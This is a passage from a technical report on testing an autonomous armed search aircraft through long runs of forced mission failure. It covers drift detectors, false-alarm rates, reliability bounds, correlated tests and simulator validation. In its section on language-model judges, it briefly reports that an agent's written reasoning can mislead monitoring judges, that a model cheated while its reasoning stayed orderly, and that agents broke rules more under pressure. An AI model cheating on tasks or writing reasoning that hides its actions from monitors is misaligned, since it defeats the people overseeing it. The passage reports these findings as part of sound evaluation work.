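Testers should make the same comparison in equally long runs of successful searches, to distinguish the effects of failure from those of long operation. They also need to check hard limits separately, because a single attack on a bus among thousands of ordinary actions would barely affect the divergence.

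### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

Comparing the start of a run with the end works only once the run is over. To detect a gradual change as it happens, testers can use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector, which adds up small deviations in one direction until they amount to something. After each search, it updates a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k), with S₀ = 0

Here zᵢ is how far the latest measurement is above its normal average, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the total S never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a guide to statistical software, gives defaults of k = 0.5 and h = 5, with k chosen to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation quickly.

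Suppose that during jammed searches the aircraft normally flags an average of 10 objects for closer inspection, with a standard deviation of 2. A failure run might then go like this:

| Search | Objects flagged | z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
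| 8 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 14 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 13 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 13 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

A rule that reacted only to single counts more than three standard deviations above the average (above 16) would never have raised an alarm in this run. The running total raises one at search 12 because six counts in a row have been high. Testers must carry the total over from one search to the next, since resetting it would erase the evidence, just as resetting the aircraft does. They would also need a second total for decreases, in case the aircraft stops inspecting anything.

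According to SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, lowering h from 5 to 4 detects small shifts sooner but causes more false alarms. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the one-sided detector above gives a false alarm about once in 930 searches with h = 5 and about once in 340 with h = 4. The lower threshold detects a shift of one standard deviation after about eight searches instead of ten. That earlier warning might justify the extra false alarms if an armed aircraft is drifting toward a breakdown at search 15.

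But the aircraft carries memory from one search to the next, so the measurements are probably not independent, and false alarms may be more common than these figures suggest. Measuring such correlations can take a lot of data. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares CUSUM with other tests on simulated control tasks. For one task, it used 3,000 runs of 200 steps to estimate how rewards normally vary at each step and how rewards at different steps are correlated. A simulator can easily produce that many runs, but flying 3,000 runs of 40 hours with a single aircraft would take almost 14 years.

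Testers should also be careful about updating the baseline during a run. If it follows the aircraft's recent behavior, a slow enough drift will shift the baseline too and never raise an alarm. CUSUM also detects change rather than harm, so an alarm at search 12 might mean only that the aircraft is searching more thoroughly, which can be a sensible response.

### Language models as judges

Reading the logs of thousands of runs would take people a very long time. A faster option is to give a language model each log and a written list of criteria, and have it judge whether the behavior was acceptable. Li and colleagues scored their experiments on rule-breaking agents this way.

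The evidence on these judges is mixed. Richard and colleagues report that, on software tasks, judges that gathered their own evidence before scoring were nearly as reliable as human annotators. But in the first benchmark that compared judges of agents' behavior with expert annotations, none did well on every type of task. Verdicts also changed when researchers reworded the criteria without altering their meaning.

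The most worrying result is that an agent's written reasoning can mislead a judge. When researchers changed the reasoning but not the agent's actions, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. This is a particular danger after repeated failure, because Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning sometimes stayed orderly while it cheated. Testers could show the judge only the actions and their results, but it would then have less evidence about why the agent acted as it did.

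Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges are better suited to exploring results and choosing what people should review than to certifying a system. Even for those uses, a team should first measure the judge's error rate on runs that experts have labeled. The test should include reworded criteria and pairs of runs with the same actions but different reasoning. Using several judges gives limited protection against errors because similar models may make the same mistakes.

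Ordinary software can check the search aircraft's area and authorization exactly, so a judge would add little to those checks. A judge would be more useful for a language-model agent whose record is mostly text.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 contains a breakdown, and that a detector catches 95% of breakdowns but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

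| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No breakdown | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. Normal runs are so common that even a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are breakdowns.

The Department of Defense requires test strategies for AI-enabled systems to include measures such as precision, recall and accuracy. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, 9% for this detector, and recall is the share of breakdowns it catches, 95%. Accuracy, the share of all runs classified correctly, is the least useful of the three when breakdowns are rare. This detector's accuracy is 99.0%, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

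False alarms take up reviewers' time. If each review takes two hours, reviewers will spend almost 2,200 hours to find 95 breakdowns, or about 23 hours per breakdown. Catching every breakdown instead of 95% of them would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

Adding more detectors can cause more false alarms. If a team monitors 20 independent measures, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 18% of normal runs will set off at least one. The same happens if a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate per search and the run has 20 searches. A team should state its false-alarm rate for a whole run and for all its detectors together.

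The same detector is much more useful where breakdowns are common. If a forced-failure test of a faulty software version caused a breakdown in 1 run in 20, about 83% of the alarms would be real. Reviewers need to know where an alarm came from, because one that deserves immediate attention in a forced-failure test may be a routine false alarm in everyday operations.

Human review should start with apparent violations of hard limits, which are the most serious and usually the quickest to confirm. For alarms about drift and alarms in flight, reviewers should see the recording and relevant logs, not just a score. In flight, however, a monitor that can intervene might act before anyone has looked, so the acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the intervention does. Sending the aircraft home unnecessarily in 1% of runs may be acceptable, but shutting down a base's missile defenses that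 often may not be.

Reviewers who dismiss ten false alarms for every real one may start dismissing every alarm. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem with officers who approve an agent's recommendations. The approval rate rises both when the system improves and when approval becomes routine, so no one can tell from the rate alone which has happened. A team can check its reviewers by secretly adding recordings of known breakdowns and counting how many they catch.

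Known breakdowns are also the best way to check what the detector misses. In the example, the 98,906 runs without an alarm contain only five breakdowns, so reviewers who examined 1,000 of them at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one. Testers can instead plant faults in a simulator, for example by lowering the detection threshold a little after each failed search, and count how many the detector catches. They should include slow and subtle faults, because a detector that catches 95% of obvious ones may do much worse on a breakdown that nobody designed.

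## How many failure runs a test needs

Suppose a team makes the search aircraft fail 20 searches in a row, does this ten times, and never sees a breakdown. Those 400 hours of flying are still weak evidence, because an aircraft that broke down in one run out of five would have an 11% chance of completing all ten runs without a breakdown.

### What a clean test shows

Let p be the chance that the aircraft breaks down at some point in a run of 20 failures. If the runs are independent and p never changes, the chance that all of n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

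(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the upper limit is roughly 3/n. This approximation is inaccurate for ten runs, where it gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%.

To show that p is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 clean runs. At 40 hours each, that is about 120,000 flight hours, or almost 14 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft. A simulation running at 100 times real speed on 100 machines could complete these runs in about 12 hours, if the simulator is accurate. An error in the simulator would affect every run, so adding more runs would not expose it.

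The 95% means that if p were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the team would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing 2,995 clean runs. This is different from a 95% chance that p is below 1 in 1,000, which nobody can calculate without also stating how likely they thought different values of p were before the test.

The acceptable value of p depends on how often long failure runs happen in use. If a force expects 100 of them in a campaign, a p of 1 in 1,000 gives about a 10% chance of at least one breakdown, which is probably too high for an armed aircraft. The bound also covers only the mix of conditions the team sampled. The Department of Defense warns that black-box components have unknown performance in untested scenarios, so 2,995 clean runs against one kind of jammer are poor evidence of how the system would behave against another.

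If one of the runs ends in a breakdown, the team can still meet the target, but it needs about 4,740 runs in total with no second breakdown. Engineers would probably fix the fault, though. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the software, so a strict team would start counting again from zero after a fix.

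### Why short runs cannot stand in for long ones

For the same flying time, the team could fly 59,900 single failed searches and reset the aircraft after each. Whether this is as good as 2,995 long runs depends on how the risk changes during a run. The hazard at depth k, written h_k, is the chance of a breakdown at the k-th failure, given that there was none before it. The chance of a breakdown somewhere in a run of 20 is then:

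p = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₂₀)

If the hazard is the same at every depth, short searches work just as well as long runs. After 59,900 clean short searches, the upper limit on the hazard is about 0.00005, which gives a p of 1 in 1,000 over 20 failures. But if the hazard is zero for the first 14 failures and 1% for each of the last six, every short search would be clean even though about 6% of long runs would end in a breakdown. A corrupted map or a falling detection threshold could easily produce this pattern.

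The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the software's failure probability changes during a mission, testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each point in the mission and test it there, which takes more testing than if the probability were constant.

Real test programs also include runs that end early because of weather, a mechanical fault or an unexpected success. These runs are still useful up to the depth they reached. To estimate h_k, the team divides the number of breakdowns at the k-th failure by the number of runs that got that far without one. With 300 runs and no breakdowns, the results might be:

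| Depth (failures in a row) | Runs that reached it | 95% upper limit on the hazard there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 15 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 13.9% |

Tests provide the least evidence about the later failures, which matter most, because fewer runs reach them. If two of the 60 runs that reached the fifteenth failure had broken down there, the estimated hazard at that point would be 3.3%. Dividing by all 300 runs would give 0.7%, which is too low because 240 of those runs never reached the fifteenth failure.

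This estimate assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how close the aircraft was to a breakdown. If a safety officer ends runs whenever the aircraft starts to behave oddly, the runs most likely to end in a breakdown will be cut short, and the estimated hazard will be too low. The team should count those runs as breakdowns, or at least report the result both ways.

Early endings also explain why a forced-failure test saves so much time. Under ordinary jamming, it takes about 145 hours on average to get one run of 20 failures, so collecting 2,995 of them would take about 433,000 hours. If the testers make success impossible, each run takes 40 hours.

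### When 3,000 runs are worth 300

The bound assumes that the runs are independent, but it does not require independence between searches within a run, which the aircraft's memory links. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, note that engineers usually justify independence by arguing that the software and its surroundings effectively reset between tests. The team should therefore leave the memory alone during a run but restore the aircraft and the range to a fresh starting condition between runs.

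Repeated scenarios are a common way to lose independence. Suppose a team simulates 3,000 runs by taking 100 scenarios and repeating each one 30 times with different random noise. If m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of independent runs is roughly:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.3, the 3,000 runs give only as much information as about 309 independent runs, and the upper limit on p rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, they would be equivalent to only 100. The formula comes from the statistics of averages and is only a rough guide for rare events. The team can't estimate ρ from the outcomes of a test with no anomalies, because they are all the same. It could estimate ρ from something that varies, such as how far the detection threshold drifted,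 or avoid the problem by running 3,000 different scenarios once each.

Repeated runs of a language-model agent on the same task can be far from independent. Khanal and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an older model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of single attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on about 2% of tasks. It did so on 25%, probably because some tasks were consistently easy for it and others consistently hard.

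A test can use the same software in every aircraft, because that software is what the team wants to learn about. But if ten aircraft share a map and face the same jammer at the same time, their ten runs may provide little more evidence than a single run.

Writing the software twice does not solve the problem either. If two separately written detectors each mistake a weather radar for a target in 1 run in 1,000, both will do so in only 1 run in a million if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested for independence using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Both detectors could mistake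 a weather radar for a target if it closely resembles a military one.

Salako and Zhao model a different kind of link, in which one failure makes the next more likely. Applied to whole runs of the search aircraft, their model has two quantities: the chance x that any given run ends in a breakdown, and the chance λ that a run does so if the previous one did. The chance that n runs are all clean is:

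(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

If x is 1% and λ is 90%, an aircraft has about a 5% chance of passing 2,995 runs. The test then rules out only breakdown rates above 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000, because breakdowns come in bursts averaging ten runs and the test has only about a tenth as many chances to catch one. If λ is 100%, every run has the same result as the first, and the chance of passing is 99% however long the test continues.

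In Salako and Zhao's most pessimistic calculations, an assessor who allows even a small chance that test results are positively correlated grows more confident as clean tests accumulate, but eventually becomes less confident. After enough clean tests, it may be more likely that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures than that the system is very reliable. Their 2022 follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, shows that a few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident than none, partly because they are evidence against positive correlation. A team can get some of the same reassurance by planting faults and checking that the test catches them.

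### The limits worked out in 1993 and 2016

Civil aviation requires far more testing, because engineers want some systems to have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure. Butler and Finelli considered a system with that chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

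Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. The search aircraft has some of this advantage in simulation, where a 40-hour run takes 24 minutes at 100 times real speed. But they warn that slow systems usually do more computing per input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. If a person spent two hours judging each of the 2,995 runs, the total would be about 6,000 hours.

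Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take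 11 billion miles.

More frequent events are much easier to test for. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million miles without a crash, about a month's driving, would show that the cars crash no more often than people do. They also mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, the search aircraft would need 693 clean runs instead of 2,995, but an aircraft that just missed the target would pass half the time.

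A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner, but a maker with 100,000 cars on the road has already put them into use. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. In the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) correctly calculated that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is more useful for monitoring a fielded system than for deciding whether to field it. A military force is also likely to have far fewer than 100,000 aircraft, and few of their flying hours will fall late in a long failure run.

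### What prior evidence can add

The main objection to all these figures is that they use only the test results, even though testers already know something about how the weapon works. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge. It starts with a prior, which describes what an assessor believed about the breakdown rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. With no breakdowns in the data, the answer depends heavily on it, and a convenient mathematical curve may build in assumptions that nobody has justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask an assessor for only three inputs:

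- an engineering goal, ε, which is a failure rate well below the required limit;
- the assessor's confidence, θ, that the system already meets that goal;
- a lower bound on the failure rate, below which no real system could go.

Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits these inputs and reports the lowest confidence any of them would give. If b is the required limit and all n runs are clean, the lower bound drops out and the result is:

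confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

This is the case where a good aircraft only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the limit, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. For the search aircraft, suppose the goal is 1 in 10,000 and the required limit is 1 in 1,000. To become 95% confident that the aircraft meets the limit, the team would need:

| Confidence before the test that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed | Flight hours |
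|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4,490 | about 180,000 |
| 50% | 3,270 | about 131,000 |
| 75% | 2,050 | 82,000 |
| 90% | 830 | about 33,000 |

Strong prior evidence can cut the number of runs needed by almost three-quarters, but an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs more runs than the simple bound requires. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no runs, so their conclusion rests entirely on the prior.

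A high starting figure is hard to justify. One source of evidence is the record of earlier systems from the same developer. If all n earlier systems met their goal and the assessor knew nothing else, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use. Reaching 90% would take eight successes, and the earlier systems would have to be similar to the new one in ways that nobody knows how to measure. Someone would also have to know that the earlier systems met the goal, and establishing 1 in 10,000 by testing alone takes almost 30,000 clean runs for each system.

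The design of the aircraft is a more promising source of prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. Suppose a small hand-written program turns the aircraft back at the edge of its assigned area and keeps no memory between searches. Thousands of short tests of that program would count as evidence about long runs. The team would still need to check that the program's inputs stay accurate, since a navigation error can grow with time. No program that simple can decide whether an object is a military radar, so testing for attacks on the wrong target would still require long runs.

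Capping the length of a run doesn't reduce the total test time. If the aircraft had to return for a full reset after five failures, each test run would take 10 hours instead of 40. But 20 failures in use would then span four runs, so keeping the same overall risk would mean a target of 1 in 4,000 for each run. Meeting that target would take 11,982 clean runs, or about 120,000 hours. The cap's benefit is that it keeps the aircraft from reaching the long strings of failures where the hazard may be highest.

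Correlation between tests is still a problem for Bayesian methods. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a system has no faults and puts a 5% chance on positive correlation between tests. By Salako and Zhao's formula, the most cautious confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 cannot exceed about 93%, however many tests the system runs without failure.

The quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that even cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims. The search aircraft's log should therefore record the type of each breakdown.

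A commander may care less about p than about the chance of getting through the next campaign without a breakdown. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case values for such forecasts, though it assumes independent failures.

### Runs and hours for different targets

The table below shows how many runs the simple bound requires at 95% confidence, assuming the runs are independent and each has 20 failures and no breakdowns. If the runs are so correlated that ten provide only as much evidence as one independent run, the number in each row supports only the target in the row above. Methods that search a simulator for rare breakdowns can need far fewer runs.

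| Upper limit on p | Clean runs | Flight hours | Ten aircraft flying nonstop | 100 machines at 100 times real speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1,160 | 5 days | 7 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 11,960 | 50 days | 1.2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 119,800 | 1.4 years | 12 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 1.2 million | 14 years | 5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 12 million | 137 years | 50 days |
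| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 120 million | 1,370 years | 1.4 years |

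## Producing long runs of failure in simulation and on the range

A basic forced-failure test of the search aircraft needs 20 failed searches with the memory left intact, and an equally long run of successes for comparison. The team also has to settle details such as why the searches fail and what happens when the aircraft lands to refuel, and a poor choice can hide the fault they are looking for.

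### Choosing why the mission fails

Each cause of failure puts different information into the aircraft's memory:

| Cause | How testers produce it | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| No target | Leave radars off the range | Whether the aircraft strays or lowers its standards when there is nothing to find |
| Jamming | Transmit noise, or add it to the sensor data | Whether empty passes corrupt the map |
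| Decoys | Set out objects that resemble radars | Whether rejected reports distort the detection threshold |
| Broken sensor | Disconnect or freeze one sensor | Whether the software goes on trusting it |
| Refused permission | Turn down every request to enter the valley where the radar is | Whether the aircraft still obeys the twentieth refusal |
| Lost teammates | Silence the other aircraft | Whether the aircraft relies on an outdated shared map |

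Leaving the radars out is the cheapest option, but it is a poor substitute for jamming. An aircraft that marks a valley with no radar as empty is right, so its map improves with every failure, whereas under jamming the map gets worse. A team that used only empty ranges could complete thousands of failure runs without producing a corrupted map.

Constant jamming is easy to repeat, but also easy for the aircraft's software to detect. Intermittent jamming may be a harder test, because the sensor can pass its own checks between bursts and still miss the radar. Testers should also let the aircraft succeed occasionally. If it calls its operator after five failures in a row, a repeating cycle of four failures and one success would never trigger the call, even though the map could be getting steadily worse.

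The team also has to decide whether the aircraft receives any warning of the cause. If the software receives a jamming warning, it should discount its empty passes, which it probably can't do otherwise. Running the test with and without the warning shows whether a fault lies in detecting the jamming or in responding to it.

Near misses, such as searches for a radar that transmits for only ten seconds at a time, may lead the software to accept weaker evidence, while hopeless searches may lead it to give up. A long run of near misses is harder to produce because some searches will succeed by accident. If each search has a 5% chance of doing so, only 36% of runs will reach 20 failures.

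Testers can easily put operator pressure on a language-model agent by adding text. Li and colleagues found that agents broke rules somewhat more often when ordered to reach a target. Pressure could affect the search aircraft only through a setting, such as the mission's priority, or through operators who start accepting doubtful reports. Testing the operators' role requires real people and real time.

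### Keeping the memory and matching the controls

The aircraft will probably have to land for fuel several times in 40 hours, and its ground crew may restart the computer each time. A restart might reset the clock but not the map. Testers should follow the procedure units will use in the field and record every restart. Extra restarts could hide a real fault, and skipping normal ones could produce a fault that would never occur in use.

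A safeguard that stops the aircraft after five failures would keep the run from reaching 20. The team should first check that the safeguard works, then have the operator order the aircraft to continue each time it stops, as operators in a war might well do.

The successful control runs need to match the failure runs in hours as well as number of searches. If the aircraft finds each radar after 45 minutes and returns, 20 successes take only 15 hours. Testers can make it fly the full two hours, or place the radars where it will find them late. In a simulator, they can apply the same jamming to both groups and insert a clear radar signal near the end of each successful search.

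Both groups then fly the same final search with no jamming. The search might include a civilian weather radar, a military radar with an ambulance parked beside it, and a tempting target just outside the assigned area.

Run length should vary too. Some runs might stop after 1, 5 or 10 failures, and a few should continue to 30 in case a fault begins just beyond 20. If human operators take part, they should not know when a run will end, because they may be more patient with an aircraft when they know it has only one search left.

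### Stopping rules and range safety

Before the first flight, the team should write down what ends a run. On the range, a run might end after the planned number of failures, at the first violation of a hard limit, or when weather or a mechanical fault forces a stop. In simulation, it is often worth letting the run continue after a violation to see what the aircraft does next.

Because the test is meant to provoke unpredicted behavior, the aircraft should carry no live weapons and people should stay well clear. Marine Link describes a US Navy test in which an autonomous vessel suddenly accelerated during a tow, capsizing a support boat and throwing its captain into the water, from which he was rescued. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error. Nothing suggests that earlier mission failures played a part, but the accident shows how little time people near such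 a machine may have to react. If a safety officer takes 15 seconds to notice a problem and end the flight, an aircraft flying at 60 meters per second covers 900 meters in that time.

Run-time assurance, a separate monitor that overrides the main controller when the aircraft is about to cross a stated limit, can react faster. The Department of Defense recommends it partly because it lets testers explore more aggressively. But the monitor can hide a breakdown. If it turns the aircraft around just before the boundary, the range instruments will show nothing wrong. Testers should therefore record the commands the monitor overrode and judge them along with the flight path.

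### Fault injection, soak tests and failure paths

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault, such as a frozen camera image or a lost message, to see how a system responds. Testers can introduce the effects of jamming in several ways. Transmitting real noise tests the whole aircraft, but it requires range time and permission to transmit. Altering the sensor data before it reaches the mission software is easy to do and repeat, but it doesn't test how the receiver responds to jamming.

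Testers can also write a corrupted map directly into the aircraft's memory, which takes seconds instead of 40 hours. This test shows whether such a map would cause a breakdown, but not whether 20 failures would produce that map.

A soak test runs a system continuously to find faults that grow with time, such as Patriot's clock error. It has to last long enough for the fault to appear. If the aircraft's software fails to release 100 megabytes of memory an hour and has 5 gigabytes to spare, it will run out after 50 hours, so a 40-hour test will miss the fault. A soak test in which the aircraft keeps finding radars can also serve as the control for the forced-failure test.

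The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends "failure path testing", in which testers look for sequences of events that could lead to an error. The guidebook suggests simulating conditions such as invalid inputs, network failures, crashes, memory shortages and lost database connections. Testers then check whether the system reports the error, retries, falls back on another method or loses capability gradually.

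Failure path testing, as the guidebook lists it, covers faults and error handling rather than long series of failed missions, so it is not a forced-failure test despite its name. It might confirm that the search aircraft reconnects after losing its radio link. It would probably miss a map that 20 jammed searches had corrupted, because the software could process every search without an error. The guidebook also warns that the method can miss failure points that do not show up immediately. A reviewer who sees "failure path testing" in a test report should ask how many failures in a row it covered and whether the system kept its memory between them. A team could adapt the method by repeating each fault 20 times without a reset. The guidebook recommends automating these tests, which would make the repetition practical in simulation.

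### Saving and replaying the late stages

The first 14 failures take 28 hours of searching, and the team may want to see many versions of what happens next. If the team saves the aircraft's state after the 14th failure, it can replay just the last six searches in a simulator. Thirty complete 40-hour runs would take 1,200 hours, but one 28-hour run followed by thirty 12-hour replays takes 388.

All thirty replays share the same first 14 searches, so they show only what can follow from one history. Ten saved states with three replays each would take 640 hours and cover ten histories. Testers can also use copies to probe the aircraft partway through a run, for example by showing one copy a weather radar after the fifth failure while the original continues undisturbed.

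Replays are reliable only if the saved file is complete. It should include the map, sensor weights, detection threshold, learned parameters, failure counter, clock, unsent messages and the state of any random number generator. If aircraft share a map, the file should also include the other aircraft's copies. If testers leave out the clock, the restored aircraft starts with a fresh one, so loading the file removes a timing error like Patriot's and the replay looks clean. A file also can't capture physical conditions such as an overheated sensor.

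To check whether a saved copy is missing any state, testers can save a simulated aircraft after ten searches, let the original continue through the twentieth, then load the copy and feed it the same inputs. The two should take identical actions if the software is deterministic. Otherwise, the team can compare many replays of each. The comparison should run to the twentieth search because a clock missing from the copy might make no difference for the first ten hours.

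### Combining simulated and real equipment

Simulation will have to supply most of the runs. The Department of Defense recommends combining simulation with other methods in live, virtual and constructive testing. Live testing uses real equipment in real surroundings, virtual testing has real people operate simulated systems, and constructive testing simulates the people too. The department advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding the other kinds as the system matures.

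For the search aircraft, constructive tests could produce thousands of failure runs. Virtual tests could show whether real operators notice the fifteenth failure. A mixed test might have a real aircraft fly over an empty range while a computer feeds its mission software simulated radars and jamming. That test would include real clocks, vibration and navigation errors without requiring anyone to transmit jamming noise.

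A team can also install the software on a cheaper aircraft. The department suggests options ranging from a foam hobby plane to the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter. But a small aircraft may not have enough computing power to run the same software, and cutting down the software's memory to make it fit would remove the part being tested.

The simulator should run the aircraft's actual software where practical, which may require a contract that gives testers access to it. Even then, the software may behave differently in the simulator than on the aircraft. The Department of Defense's operational test manual requires evaluators to consider whether compressing or converting a model for different hardware has changed its behavior.

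Running the simulator faster than real time can also distort the results, because the decision software may be designed to work only at normal speed. At that speed, 100 machines would need about 50 days instead of 12 hours to finish 2,995 runs, which is slow but feasible. A team could run a small sample at both speeds and use the faster one only if the results match.

### Why long runs magnify simulator errors

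Small errors in a simulator can build up over a long run. Suppose each failed search lowers the detection threshold by 5% in the real aircraft but by 4% in the simulator, and the aircraft starts reporting weather radars once the threshold drops below 40% of its original value.

| Failed searches | Real threshold | Simulated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 77% | 82% |
| 10 | 60% | 66% |
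| 15 | 46% | 54% |
| 18 | 40% (breakdown) | 48% |
| 20 | 36% | 44% |

The real aircraft always breaks down at the eighteenth failure. The simulated one would break down only at the twenty-third, so it passes every run of 20. Someone who checked it against single searches would have found an error of only one percentage point and might have approved the simulator.

Learned components can make the problem worse. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A slightly different signal could send the simulated aircraft to another valley, and the rest of its flight would have little in common with the real one. Testers therefore cannot reasonably expect a simulator to reproduce a particular 40-hour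 flight, but it should reproduce the range of outcomes over many flights.

### Checking the simulator with a few long flights

The best way to check the simulator is to fly a few complete failure runs and compare them with the simulated ones. Five runs take 200 flight hours. They are almost useless for estimating how often breakdowns occur, since five runs without a breakdown are compatible with a breakdown rate of up to 45%. But they can test the simulator's predictions about quantities that change in every run, such as the detection threshold.

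To compare the averages, the team can calculate:

z = (live average − simulated average) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation across runs and n is the number of live runs. Suppose the simulated threshold after 20 failures averages 44% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and five live runs average 36%. The denominator is 5 / √5, or about 2.2 points, so z is about −3.6. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the simulator were accurate. The team should make the same comparison after 5, 10 and 15 failures to see when the simulated and live thresholds begin to differ.

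The Department of Defense advises comparing variability as well as averages. Variability matters because breakdowns may come from unusual runs rather than typical ones, but five flights are too few to estimate it well. If their standard deviation were 5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14. A simulator can therefore pass this check and still understate how often the threshold falls dangerously low.

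If the comparison fails, engineers will adjust the simulator until it matches the live runs. The team then needs new flights to check the adjusted simulator, because the old ones no longer provide an independent test. It also needs new flights after any major software update that affects the memory.

### A test matrix for the search aircraft

The matrix below is one reasonable starting point. Every run has 20 searches and ends with the same final search.

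| Condition | Simulated runs | Flown runs |
|---|---|---|
| All searches succeed (control) | 300 | 5 |
| No radar present | 300 | 0 |
| Constant jamming, with a warning | 300 | 0 |
| Constant jamming, no warning | 300 | 5 |
| Intermittent jamming, no warning | 300 | 0 |
| Jamming, with a success after every four failures | 300 | 0 |
| Decoys | 300 | 0 |
| One broken sensor | 300 | 0 |
| Permission always refused | 300 | 0 |
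| Teammates lost | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 3,000 | 10 |

The flown runs take 400 hours and cover only the control and unannounced constant jamming, because comparing these two shows most clearly what failure adds to the effects of long operation. The other conditions are tested only in simulation, which assumes that a simulator accurate for jamming is also accurate for decoys or a broken sensor. A team that doubts this should move some flights to those conditions.

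After 300 runs without a breakdown in one condition, the upper limit on the breakdown rate in that condition is about 1%. The 3,000 runs together do not establish a limit of 1 in 1,000 in the field, because the conditions will not occur equally often in a war and the control runs include no mission failures.

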